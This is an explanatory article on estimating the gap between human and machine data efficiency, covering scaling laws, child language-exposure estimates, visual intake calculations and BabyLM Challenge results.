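# Extrapolating when machine learning could match human data efficiency

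## What does it mean for a learner to be data-efficient?

Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, measures how little training data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Interest in it comes largely from comparing people with language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Language models read text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* starts from similar figures of perhaps a hundred million words for a 12-year-old and tens of trillions of tokens for a model. By either estimate, the model is trained on at least tens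 of thousands of times as much language as the person takes in.

People try to predict when that ratio will shrink because it could affect how soon AI can do most of the work in the economy. With current methods, AI might first need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. A learner as efficient as a person would need only as many examples as a person does, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) estimates that developers could gather those in a few months. Data efficiency also matters because the supply of text is growing much more slowly than the computation used for training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 1.03× a year for text on the web, against about 4× a year for the computation that developers spend on training.

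People draw different conclusions from the gap between human and machine data efficiency. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* contrasts Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who appears to take it as evidence that much better algorithms remain to be found, with Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who takes it as evidence that human-level AI is not close, since nobody knows how to close the gap. Measuring how the gap changes over time would provide evidence on this disagreement that a single ratio cannot.

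### How a model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over D tokens.

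The usual score is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Lower is better. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, because e^1.94 is about 7. Losses are comparable only when measured on the same test text, split into tokens in the same way.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, roughly 6 × N × D. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. One full pass through the training data is an epoch. Developers have mostly used each piece of text about once, but this varies by source. Training for Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, covered less than a quarter of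 its news collection and went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

After pretraining, models are post-trained on demonstrations, feedback and tasks with checkable answers. Data is harder to count at this stage. Dwarkesh Podcast points out that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common post-training method has the model generate hundreds to thousands of attempts at a single task. Those attempts could count as one item of data or as many, depending on the counting method.

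### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size and training tokens. The one that most discussions of data efficiency use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with

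L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

and published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, and it falls as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite training data, and it is the term that matters most here. The exponent β controls how quickly this term shrinks as the amount of text grows. With β = 0.28, doubling the text cuts the term by about 18%, and halving the term takes about twelve times as much text.

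Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a model-size penalty of 0.083, a data penalty of 0.163, and a total loss of about 1.94. With these constants, limited data adds about twice as much to the loss as limited model size, even at 1.4 trillion tokens.

That last statement depends heavily on the constants used. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They traced the poor fit of the published constants to the rounding of β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, and to a fitting procedure that stopped before it found the best values. The original team confirmed the early stopping. In the corrected fit, Chinchilla's two penalties are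 nearly equal, at 0.081 for size and 0.075 for data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results on C4, a public collection of web text, with the two exponents set equal, and got different constants again.

| Fit | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
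| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, on C4 | 1.87 | 521 | 1488 | 0.353 | 0.353 |

The fivefold increase in B may make little difference within the range of the experiments, because a larger B combined with a larger β can give nearly the same curve there. The standard error on the corrected B is 1,293, more than half the estimate. The curves diverge outside the range of the experiments, and the amount of text a person takes in over a lifetime falls outside it. The smallest training set in the original experiments was 5 billion tokens, about 25 times what a person takes in by adulthood. The runs used to fit the formula also lasted less than one epoch, so it describes training on text the model hasn't already seen.

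One use of the formula is to find the compute-optimal split, the division of a fixed compute budget between model size and tokens that gives the lowest loss. Since compute is about 6ND, fixing it means that a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula, set the derivative with respect to N to zero, and the optimum falls where

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

When α and β are close, the two penalties are about equal at the optimum, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives. The corrected constants give a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The published constants give about 70, and this mismatch is a good reason to distrust them.

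Training on twenty tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it optimises nothing else. Current practice is different. A developer who expects to serve a model to many users will prefer a small one that is cheaper to run, and will train it on far more text, sometimes 2,000 tokens per parameter according to Kim and colleagues. Developers therefore use so much text partly for economic reasons, since text has been cheap relative to computation.

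### The data-efficiency multiplier

A new training method that lowers the loss by 0.05 may be a large advance or a trivial one, depending on how hard that reduction is to get by other means. The data-efficiency multiplier expresses the improvement as how many times more data a reference method would need to match it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) explains how to calculate it. The first step is to train the reference method on several amounts of data and fit a curve of loss against tokens. The next is to train the new method on D tokens and use the curve to find D′, the number of tokens the reference method would need to reach the same loss. The multiplier is D′/D.

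Suppose the reference method follows the Chinchilla formula with the model fixed at 70 billion parameters. On 100 billion tokens, its data penalty is 0.342 and its loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.342, or about 2.115. A new method with the same model size and data reaches a loss of 2.05. The reference method would need a data penalty of about 0.277 to match that loss. Solving 410.7/D′^0.28 = 0.277 gives D′ of roughly 213 billion tokens, so the multiplier is about 2.1.

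The multiplier in this example also depends heavily on the reference curve and where along it the comparison is made. The same improvement of 0.065 in loss would give a multiplier of about 6 at 1.4 trillion tokens, where the curve is flatter, and about 3 at 100 billion tokens with the corrected constants. If the new method reached a loss below 1.77, the multiplier would be undefined, because the 70-billion-parameter reference model cannot reach that loss with any amount of text. Kotha and Liang avoid the most serious of these problems by keeping all their estimates within the range where they had measured the reference curve.

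Their own results show that the figure also depends on the reference, so a large multiplier can mean either a good method or a poor reference. They trained models of 150 million parameters on generic web text and then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens from a target domain. Mixing some generic text into the fine-tuning gave multipliers of 1.09 for code, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.87 for instruction following. These figures count only target tokens as data, although generic text made up nearly all of the 4 billion tokens in each run. In another comparison they changed only the schedule on which the training procedure shrinks its adjustments to the parameters, and the multiplier for mathematics was 28.47. The target text comes last in that set-up, so a reference schedule that shrinks the adjustments from the start leaves the model little room to learn from it.

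The gap between people and machines can be measured the same way, with a person in place of the new method, by counting how many tokens a model needs to match what the person can do after D tokens. Loss is an awkward measure for this comparison because people do not spend their lives practising next-token prediction. Dwarkesh Podcast instead defines sample efficiency as the amount of data a learner must see in a domain to operate fluently in it. This kind of competence is closer to what most people care about, but it is much harder to fit a curve to, and a multiplier in loss may not translate into the same multiplier in competence.

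### Saving text and saving operations

Data efficiency is different from compute efficiency, which concerns how many operations a method needs to reach a given performance. Chinchilla illustrates the difference. DeepMind trained it with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, and did better on nearly every test. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that switching from the previous rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time. This was a major advance in compute efficiency, but it required developers to use more training text.

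Extra computation can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Kim and colleagues restricted their models to 200 million tokens of web text and placed no limit on computation. They estimate that by training many models repeatedly on the same text and averaging their predictions, they could reach a loss for which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data. Some methods save both data and computation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a model that first trains on patterns from simple computer-generated grids and then learns ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, with slightly better predictions at the end. According to the essay, such joint savings will probably run out, so further reductions in text will increasingly require more computation.

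Most published estimates of progress concern compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, with very wide uncertainty. This figure doesn't measure how quickly models are becoming able to learn from less text. Ho and colleagues separate the two rates by giving the scaling law an "effective" model size and an "effective" amount of data, each of which grows as methods improve. Because compute is proportional to parameters times data (N × D), the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Effective compute can therefore grow quickly whether effective data grows quickly, slowly or not at all.

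### What a projection needs

Any forecast of when machines will match people requires a starting gap, a yearly rate of improvement in data efficiency, and a rule for what counts as data. If the rate holds steady, the arithmetic is short:

years = log(gap) / log(yearly improvement factor)

If machine learning needs 100,000 times as much data as a human, and that need falls threefold each year, it would match human data efficiency in about ten and a half years. If the need falls by a factor of 1.5 each year, it would take about 28 years. These rates are illustrations, and a steady rate is itself an assumption. Some improvements are one-off gains that shorten the wait without changing the rate. At the threefold pace, a single fivefold reduction in data needs would shorten the wait by about a year and a half.

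Projections also depend on how better methods improve data efficiency. If they act like a multiplier on D, a given advance is equivalent to multiplying the data by the same factor at every scale. If they raise the exponent β, the advantage changes with the amount of text, and a multiplier measured on trillions of tokens may not hold at a few hundred million. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to raise the exponents, and noted that theory allows a β of up to one half for training procedures of this kind. Ho and colleagues tested both possibilities against historical models. Their preferred version has fixed exponents, but versions with changing exponents predicted held-out results about as well, so these results do not establish which form a projection should use.

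The forecast date can depend as much on how data is counted as on how fast data efficiency improves. A forecaster has to decide whether a child's sight and hearing count alongside words, whether a second epoch counts as new data, and whether text written by a model counts at all. A counting rule that cut the gap from 100,000-fold to 1,000-fold would bring the date forward by about four years at the threefold pace and about eleven at the slower one.

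## How much more data do models take in than people?

Most estimates of how many words a child hears are based on recorders that children carry in a pocket. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) used such an estimate to set the rules of a contest for training language models on a child's amount of text. The estimate came from day-long recordings of 329 English-speaking families around Denver, with children between two months and four years old. Software picked out the adult voices and counted an average of about 12,700 words in a 12-hour day, or 4.6 million a year. Because families differ a lot, Warstadt and colleagues used a range of 2 to 7 million words a year. Over 12 years that comes to 24 to 84 million words, which they rounded up to 100 million. Researchers now commonly use 100 million words as the figure for a child of 12 or 13.

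The word counts from the recordings include overheard speech as well as speech meant for the child, but not speech from other children, television or anything the child reads. After the first five months, the number of adult words barely changed with age, which gives some support for extrapolating the yearly rate. However, the data stop at age four, before school and books.

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, set wider bounds and went up to age 20. His upper bound for speech alone is about a million words a month, or roughly 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, which brings the total to as much as 400 million. Children who grow up with little talk around them may hear 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by age 20. Frank points out that these children can still learn the rules of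 a new board game at school.

Other estimates for adults fall inside these bounds. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of about 350 million words for an average college-aged person. Dwarkesh Podcast bases its figure of 200 million tokens on 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, 16 waking hours a day for 18 years would give about 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, so the published figure is rounded down. The hourly rate is about twice what the Denver recorders picked up. Reading, screens and other children would have to supply the other half, which is plausible for a teenager but less so for a toddler.

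At three quarters of a word per token, Frank's bounds run from about 40 million to 530 million tokens by age 20. That 13-fold range matters a lot to people who study children, but it can't explain a gap between models and people of a factor of tens of thousands or more.

### How much text goes into a model

Developers of open models, which anyone can download, often publish how many tokens they used for training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion.

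The size of closed models' training sets is much harder to establish because many companies keep it secret. A Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, but it gives no source. The essay also describes the gap between models and people as close to a million-fold, which holds only towards the top of that range. A model would need 200 trillion tokens to reach a million times a person's 200 million, and at 40 trillion the ratio is 200,000.

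Llama 3.1 took in about 110,000 times as many tokens as the child's 133 million (100 million words), and Llama 4 Scout about 300,000 times as many. Older estimates of the gap are smaller because the models were smaller. Frank estimated three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by comparing people with models trained on 0.5 to 3.6 trillion tokens, and Warstadt and colleagues estimated three or four. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) gives five to six, which means 10 to 100 trillion words of training text if a child takes in 100 million. The four published totals above are in the lower part of that range, at about 11 to 30 trillion words.

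All of these ratios compare how much data models and people took in, not how much they needed. Llama 4 Scout's training set was almost 30 times the size of Chinchilla's, so by this measure the gap widened almost 30-fold in about three years. Developers used more text because it was cheap, not because training methods had become 30 times worse.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much text models need, using a family of small open models called Pythia. On a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the 160-million-parameter model rose from chance to 74% over about 300 billion tokens, and the 410-million-parameter model reached 81%. That much text is about 2,300 times a child's 100 million words. The paper presents the comparison only as an illustration, and grammar is a small part of what a 13-year-old can do. Training models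 on as much text as a child takes in is a more direct test.

Even with equal data, it is hard to say when a model has matched a child. Frank notes that researchers tend to test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of help, usually with pictures or objects in front of them. This difference may explain part of the apparent gap. He still expects a gap under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests that models pass and have read only a tiny fraction as much.

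### What the eyes add

Counting only words leaves out nearly everything a child takes in. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who ran AI research at Meta for 12 years, has made the best-known estimate of the rest. In a March 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which gives a total of roughly 1,000 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). He put a model's training text at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes, in a passage that *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces at more length. By these figures, the four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data as the model.

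The weak point in LeCun's estimate is the figure of 20 megabytes a second. Each human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so his figure works out at 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per fibre per second. (A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) Measured rates are much lower. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) found that guinea-pig ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, each send 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. They recorded the cells' output while showing the retinas films of natural scenes. They showed each film 60 to 100 times to measure the noise, which is the variation in a cell's responses from one showing to the next. Subtracting the noise from the total variation in the responses leaves the information about the film.

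The guinea pig retina's roughly 100,000 ganglion cells together send an estimated 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about ten times as many, and Live Science reported a corresponding figure of about 10 million bits a second, though nobody measured this in people. These totals treat each cell as an independent channel, but neighbouring cells send partly overlapping information, so the true totals are probably lower. Rates in isolated retinas seem close to those in living animals. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* gives a median of 7.5 bits a second per cell in awake mice, against 6.2 in isolated tissue. The per-fibre figure of about 10 bits a second seems sound to within a factor of two.

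The two eyes see much the same scene, so we can assume that the second adds only a fifth to that figure, for a combined 12 million bits a second. By age 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds.

12 million bits per second × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or about 300 terabytes

A 40-trillion-token training set, if all of it is text, takes up 80 terabytes at two bytes a token, and the child's eyes have supplied about four times as much. But most of that storage space is redundant. A token is about four characters long, and English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the training set holds perhaps 4 bits per token, or 20 terabytes in all. By this measure, the child has taken in 15 times as much as the training set contains. This comparison is more consistent because Koch and colleagues measured information, not storage. With LeCun's original inputs,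 the ratio for a 12-year-old would have been about 170.

LeCun has since lowered his estimate of a child's visual intake too. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a 2026 talk in Paris in which he put all the text on the internet at about 100 terabytes and a four-year-old's visual intake at about the same. That implies the child takes in about 1.7 megabytes a second, close to the 1.5 megabytes implied by the guinea-pig measurements. He still concludes that people learn most of what they know from watching the world.

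Even the corrected total probably overstates what a child could learn from. A child who eats breakfast in the same kitchen for 12 years receives very similar signals every morning, and the calculation counts them as new each time. No one knows how much to discount for this, so published counts vary widely. Dwarkesh Podcast puts all sensory input from birth to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A total of 100 billion would be about 260 tokens for each waking second. At 4 bits a token, the retina's output would be 3 million tokens a second, so two estimates of how much data the eye provides can differ about 10,000-fold even when they agree on its output.

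Other estimates of human data intake are more extreme in both directions. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* estimates that the sense receptors take in 159,000 terabytes of raw signals by age 30. Nearly all of this is vision, at around a hundred times the rate the optic nerve appears to carry, so most of it never leaves the eye. At the other extreme, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) reviews measurements from most of the past century and concludes that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A good player of Twenty Questions, for instance, can identify one item from about a million possibilities in a few seconds, which is 20 bits. If a person learned only at that rate, the total by age 18 would be under 500 megabytes, and the model would have taken in about 42,000 times as much. Listening to 2,000 words an hour would use 3 of the 10 bits available each second.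 But the limit applies to what people can do with information from moment to moment, and the brain may well learn from more than that.

### People who cannot see or hear

If sensory data explained why people need so few words, people with much less of it should need many more words or end up less capable. Dwarkesh Podcast argues that neither happens. It says blind and deaf people may lack skills tied to the missing sense, but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* likewise says that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, though it also links seeing what words refer to with learning them faster. Dwarkesh Podcast adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, but gives no count.

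Blind children's general ability is strong evidence against measuring data in raw bits. Steven Byrnes makes this argument, and recalls that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. If so, losing vision cuts a child's sensory data a hundredfold, with little effect on general ability. No one would expect a language model trained on 1% of its usual data to be about as capable.

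However, the gap this argument leaves is still smaller than the gap in words. One per cent of 300 terabytes is 3 terabytes, and the training text contains 20 terabytes of information, only about seven times as much. Blind children also keep hearing, touch and movement, which may matter far more than their share of the bits suggests. Deafblind people would be a harder test. Byrnes includes them in his argument but cites no study, and they too can learn from touch and movement.

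Blind children also still have conversations. Frank suggests that part of the human advantage comes from adults simplifying what they say to children and from children taking part. In the Denver recordings, two-year-olds had about 500 back-and-forth exchanges with adults a day. A word that answers a child's own question probably teaches more than a word on a web page, but nobody knows how much more.

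Another problem with counting what people see is that many models also train on images. Developers turn images into tokens and mix them with text, and the totals above don't separate the two. A comparison that includes what a child sees should also include the model's images. For example, a billion photographs of 100 kilobytes each would take up 100 terabytes, more than the 80 terabytes that 40 trillion tokens of text occupy. A model trained on that many photographs would have taken in more than half as much as a 12-year-old, measured in stored bytes. The sighted child's lead over a text-only model is therefore a poor guide to the lead over a model that trains on images and video.

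### Evolution as training

A newborn's brain is already organised, whereas a new model starts from random parameters. Some developmental psychologists think that infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, agents and events, and others think that the brain's structure lets them acquire it quickly. Frank lists this inheritance among the possible reasons for the gap. On a stronger version of this idea, evolution was humanity's pretraining, so a model's whole training set should be compared with hundreds of millions of years of ancestral experience.

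Dwarkesh Podcast replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. The essay gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, against terabytes for a leading model. The genome actually fits in 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion base pairs and each takes one of four values, which needs only two bits. Even if the genome did nothing except set the strengths of the brain's connections, which the essay numbers at 100 trillion, it would have one bit for every 17,000 connections. People must therefore learn most of what their brains store during their own lifetimes.

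That rules out an inherited trained network, but not an inheritance that saves a great deal of data. At 4 bits a token, the 200 million tokens of language that a person takes in by adulthood hold only about 100 megabytes, and the genome could in principle contain several times as much. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, but a few megabytes of well-chosen instructions about what to attend to and what to find rewarding could make a large difference to how fast a child learns. Dwarkesh Podcast allows for something like this in an essay that describes evolution as having found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue. The essay credits this view partly to Adam Marblestone, a guest on the podcast.

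If that account is right, evolution helps explain the gap but adds little to the count of data that humans take in. What an animal learns mostly dies with it, and selection passes on only the genes of those that reproduced, so the ancestors' experience was never training data in the way that a model's text is. Researchers who wanted the same benefit would have to find those settings and goals through experiments, which might be very expensive but would not require more text. The essay's other reply is that evolution cannot explain why models still need so many examples to learn a new skill after pretraining.

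### The gap under each way of counting

The table below divides the model's total by the person's, so a value below 1 means the person took in more. Unless noted otherwise, the model was trained on 40 trillion tokens, all treated as text. The language-only rows are the safest starting point for a forecast about text, because they measure both sides in the same unit and use published totals for models and rough but independent estimates for people. Their ratios range from about 75,000 to a million, except in the grammar row, which uses a small model trained on far less text. The sensory rows depend almost entirely on the method used to convert sight into data, and evidence from blind people suggests that raw bits are the wrong unit. Only the grammar row ties the model's total to a stated ability, and even there the child's total is an allowance for lifetime exposure, not a measurement of how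 much language the child needs.

| What counts as the person's data | Model's total ÷ person's total | What the row assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals at the sense receptors, by age 30 | 0.0005 | Every receptor signal counts, including those that never leave the eye; text at 2 bytes a token |
| Vision by age 4, LeCun's 2024 figures | 0.02 | 80 bits a second per optic fibre; a model trained on 10 trillion tokens |
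| Vision by age 12, compared with information in text | 0.07 | About 10 bits a second per fibre; text at 4 bits a token; no discount for repeated scenes |
| Vision by age 12, compared with stored text | 0.27 | As above, with text at 2 bytes a token |
| Vision by age 4, LeCun's 2026 figures | About 1 | 100 terabytes each for the child's vision and for all internet text |
| A blind child's other senses, by age 12 | 7 | Vision supplies 99% of sensory data; text at 4 bits a token |
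| All senses by adulthood, in tokens | 400 | 100 billion tokens, from the middle of an estimate with no published derivation |
| Language by age 13, for a grammar test | 2,300 | 100 million words; a small model trained on 300 billion tokens |
| Language by adulthood plus the genome | 24,000 | The whole genome counts as 750 megabytes of data; evolution's trials do not count |
| Everything a person can act on, by age 18 | 42,000 | People learn at 10 bits a second |
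| Language by age 20, keen reader | 75,000 | 400 million words |
| Language by age 12, Llama 3.1 | 110,000 | 100 million words; 15 trillion training tokens |
| Language by age 12 | 300,000 | 100 million words |
| Language by age 20, little talk at home | 1,000,000 | 30 million words and no reading |
| Language by adulthood, largest closed models | 1,000,000 | 200 million tokens; an unconfirmed 200 trillion training tokens |

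## What can a model learn from a child's amount of text?

The BabyLM Challenge tests what a model can learn from as much text as a child gets. Researchers in linguistics, cognitive science and machine learning have held the contest every year since 2023. In the larger of its two main tracks, entrants train a model from random parameters on at most 100 million words, the usual estimate of what a child has heard by age 12. The smaller track allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

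The organisers supply a collection of text that entrants can use. According to Warstadt and colleagues, about 56% of the 2023 collection was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% was meant for children or suitable for them. Speech addressed to children rose from 5% of the collection in 2023 to 29% by 2025.

At first, entrants could train on the text as many times as they liked. In the 2024 round, more computation brought higher scores, which favoured well-funded teams and rewarded repeating the text hundreds of times, which no child experiences. Since 2025 the organisers have capped the total number of words a model trains on, counting repeats, at ten times the track's word limit.

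The rules on outside help have loosened. Under the rules in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), an entrant may now use an approved outside model to write training text or to grade the new model's attempts. Any words the new model reads from the outside model count towards the limit, but the text the outside model was trained on does not. Distillation, in which the new model learns from the outside model's output probabilities, is allowed only if the outside model's training words count too. A recent score can therefore depend partly on far more text than a child's.

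### The tests

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. EWoK uses a similar method to test basic knowledge of the physical and social world. Entity tracking tests whether a model can tell what a box contains after someone has moved objects in and out of it.

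GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE test reading comprehension, such as the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on so little text score at or near chance when they attempt these tasks directly, so entrants first fine-tune them on labelled examples, up to 10,000 per task since 2025. A good GLUE score therefore reflects those examples as well as the 100 million words. Recent rounds also measure how well a model's predictions match human reading times and the order in which children learn words, but these tests measure resemblance to people more than ability.

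### Results from 2023 to 2026

ELC-BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, won both main tracks in 2023. Each of its layers receives a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers, while a layer in a standard design receives only the latest output. Trained on 100 million words, ELC-BERT scored 85% on BLiMP, against 84% for Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times as much text. ELC-BERT also led overall, 74 to 71, because of a test of whether models prefer grammatical rules to superficial cues, which counted for a fifth of the total. Llama 2 led on GLUE, 84 to 78, even though it was given only examples in its prompt while ELC-BERT was fine-tuned.

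GPT-BERT, which is trained both to fill in hidden tokens and to predict the next one, won both tracks in 2024, according to *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025). *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports that it scored about 86% on BLiMP, 2.5 points below the human score. That human score, 88.6%, is how often individual crowd workers agreed with the test's answers. The majority view of a group of workers agreed 96.4% of the time, which suggests that carelessness accounts for many of the individual errors. GPT-BERT scored about 10 points below the majority view.

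In 2025, with the cap in place, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' rerun of GPT-BERT. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, against 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. In the smaller track, the winner focused its training on the words that were hardest for it to predict, and beat the baseline by one point.

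The leading 10-million-word entry on 8 September 2026 came from Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system at Zhejiang University. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entry averaged 42.25 over nine tests, less than half a point ahead of the next team. A new track for models of English, Dutch and Chinese had a clearer leader. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, used a language model to shorten and translate their training text and scored 52.4, against a baseline of 45.9.

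| Round and word limit | Leading entry | Its score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 100 million | ELC-BERT | 74 (weighted average) | Llama 2: 71; best baseline: 60 |
| 2023, 10 million | ELC-BERT | 66 (weighted average) | Best baseline: 50 |
| 2024, 100 million | GPT-BERT | 86 (BLiMP only) | Individual people: 88.6 |
| 2025, 100 million | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 (language tasks) | GPT-BERT rerun: 63.0 |
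| 2025, 10 million | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 (language tasks) | GPT-BERT rerun: 57.3 |
| 2026, 10 million, in September | Qiushi Engine | 42.25 (nine tests) | Next team: 41.80 |
| 2026, 100 million in three languages, at submission | Qwenfant | 52.4 (track average) | Baseline: 45.9 |

The organisers have changed the tests every year, so the averages in the table do not form a trend. BLiMP has been included every year, and its top scores have fallen. With 10 million words, ELC-BERT reached 80% in 2023, while the best BLiMP score among the leading entries of September 2026 was 73%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score posted by May 2026 with 100 million words was 80.75%. The 2023 organisers made the test somewhat easier by removing sentences with words that were rare in the training text, but the cap on repeats is probably the main cause of the fall. ELC-BERT went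 through its 100 million words more than 450 times and its 10 million words more than 2,000 times, so much of the early success came from using extra computation to make up for missing text.

### Which ideas helped

Most of the winners came from changing the model's architecture or what it practises predicting. Preparing the text carefully has also helped. About 9 of the 11 points that Edman and Fraser gained on the public tests came from preparing the text, including about 6 from joining short fragments into 512-word passages. Many of the original fragments were single remarks such as "Right", so a model had nothing to connect them to. How a model splits words into tokens also matters. Charpentier and colleagues describe an entry that split words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings, and improved by about 20% on EWoK and 40% on entity tracking. But *Squeezing More from Limited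 Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats both tests as among the noisier ones, so the size of those gains is uncertain.

Attempts to make training more like childhood have mostly been disappointing. The most popular idea is a curriculum, which presents easy text before hard text. Thirteen of the 31 teams in 2023 tried one, ordering sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, and few saw consistent gains. Using the model to select text it is uncertain about, or text that most affects its predictions, worked better in 2025 than any order people designed.

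Models trained on dialogue did even worse. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), dialogue-based models scored at most 56% on BLiMP after further training with feedback, while the baseline scored 72%. Images have not helped either. Entrants could pair text with up to 2.9 million pictures, but no entry in the image track beat the organisers' baselines, and the organisers closed the track in 2026.

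These failures show that current training methods cannot get much out of the extra material, which was mostly fixed transcripts and captions. Conversation and sight may still be useful to children, who choose what to look at and get answers to what they just said.

### How much text each ability takes

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2021), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the original, which was trained on about 30 billion. Scores on most of the grammatical and semantic features they tested levelled off between 10 and 100 million words, while scores on common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension were still improving after a billion.

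Later results on grammar are similar. In 2023, ELC-BERT scored only 5 points higher on BLiMP when trained on 100 million words instead of 10 million, and RoBERTa, trained on about 300 times as much text as that, scored just 2 points higher still. BLiMP may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones, but models trained at this scale also show a good deal of grammatical knowledge on harder tests. *BabyLM's First Constructions* examined eight models from the 2024 round and found that they had learned many kinds of construction, including some that look identical on the surface.

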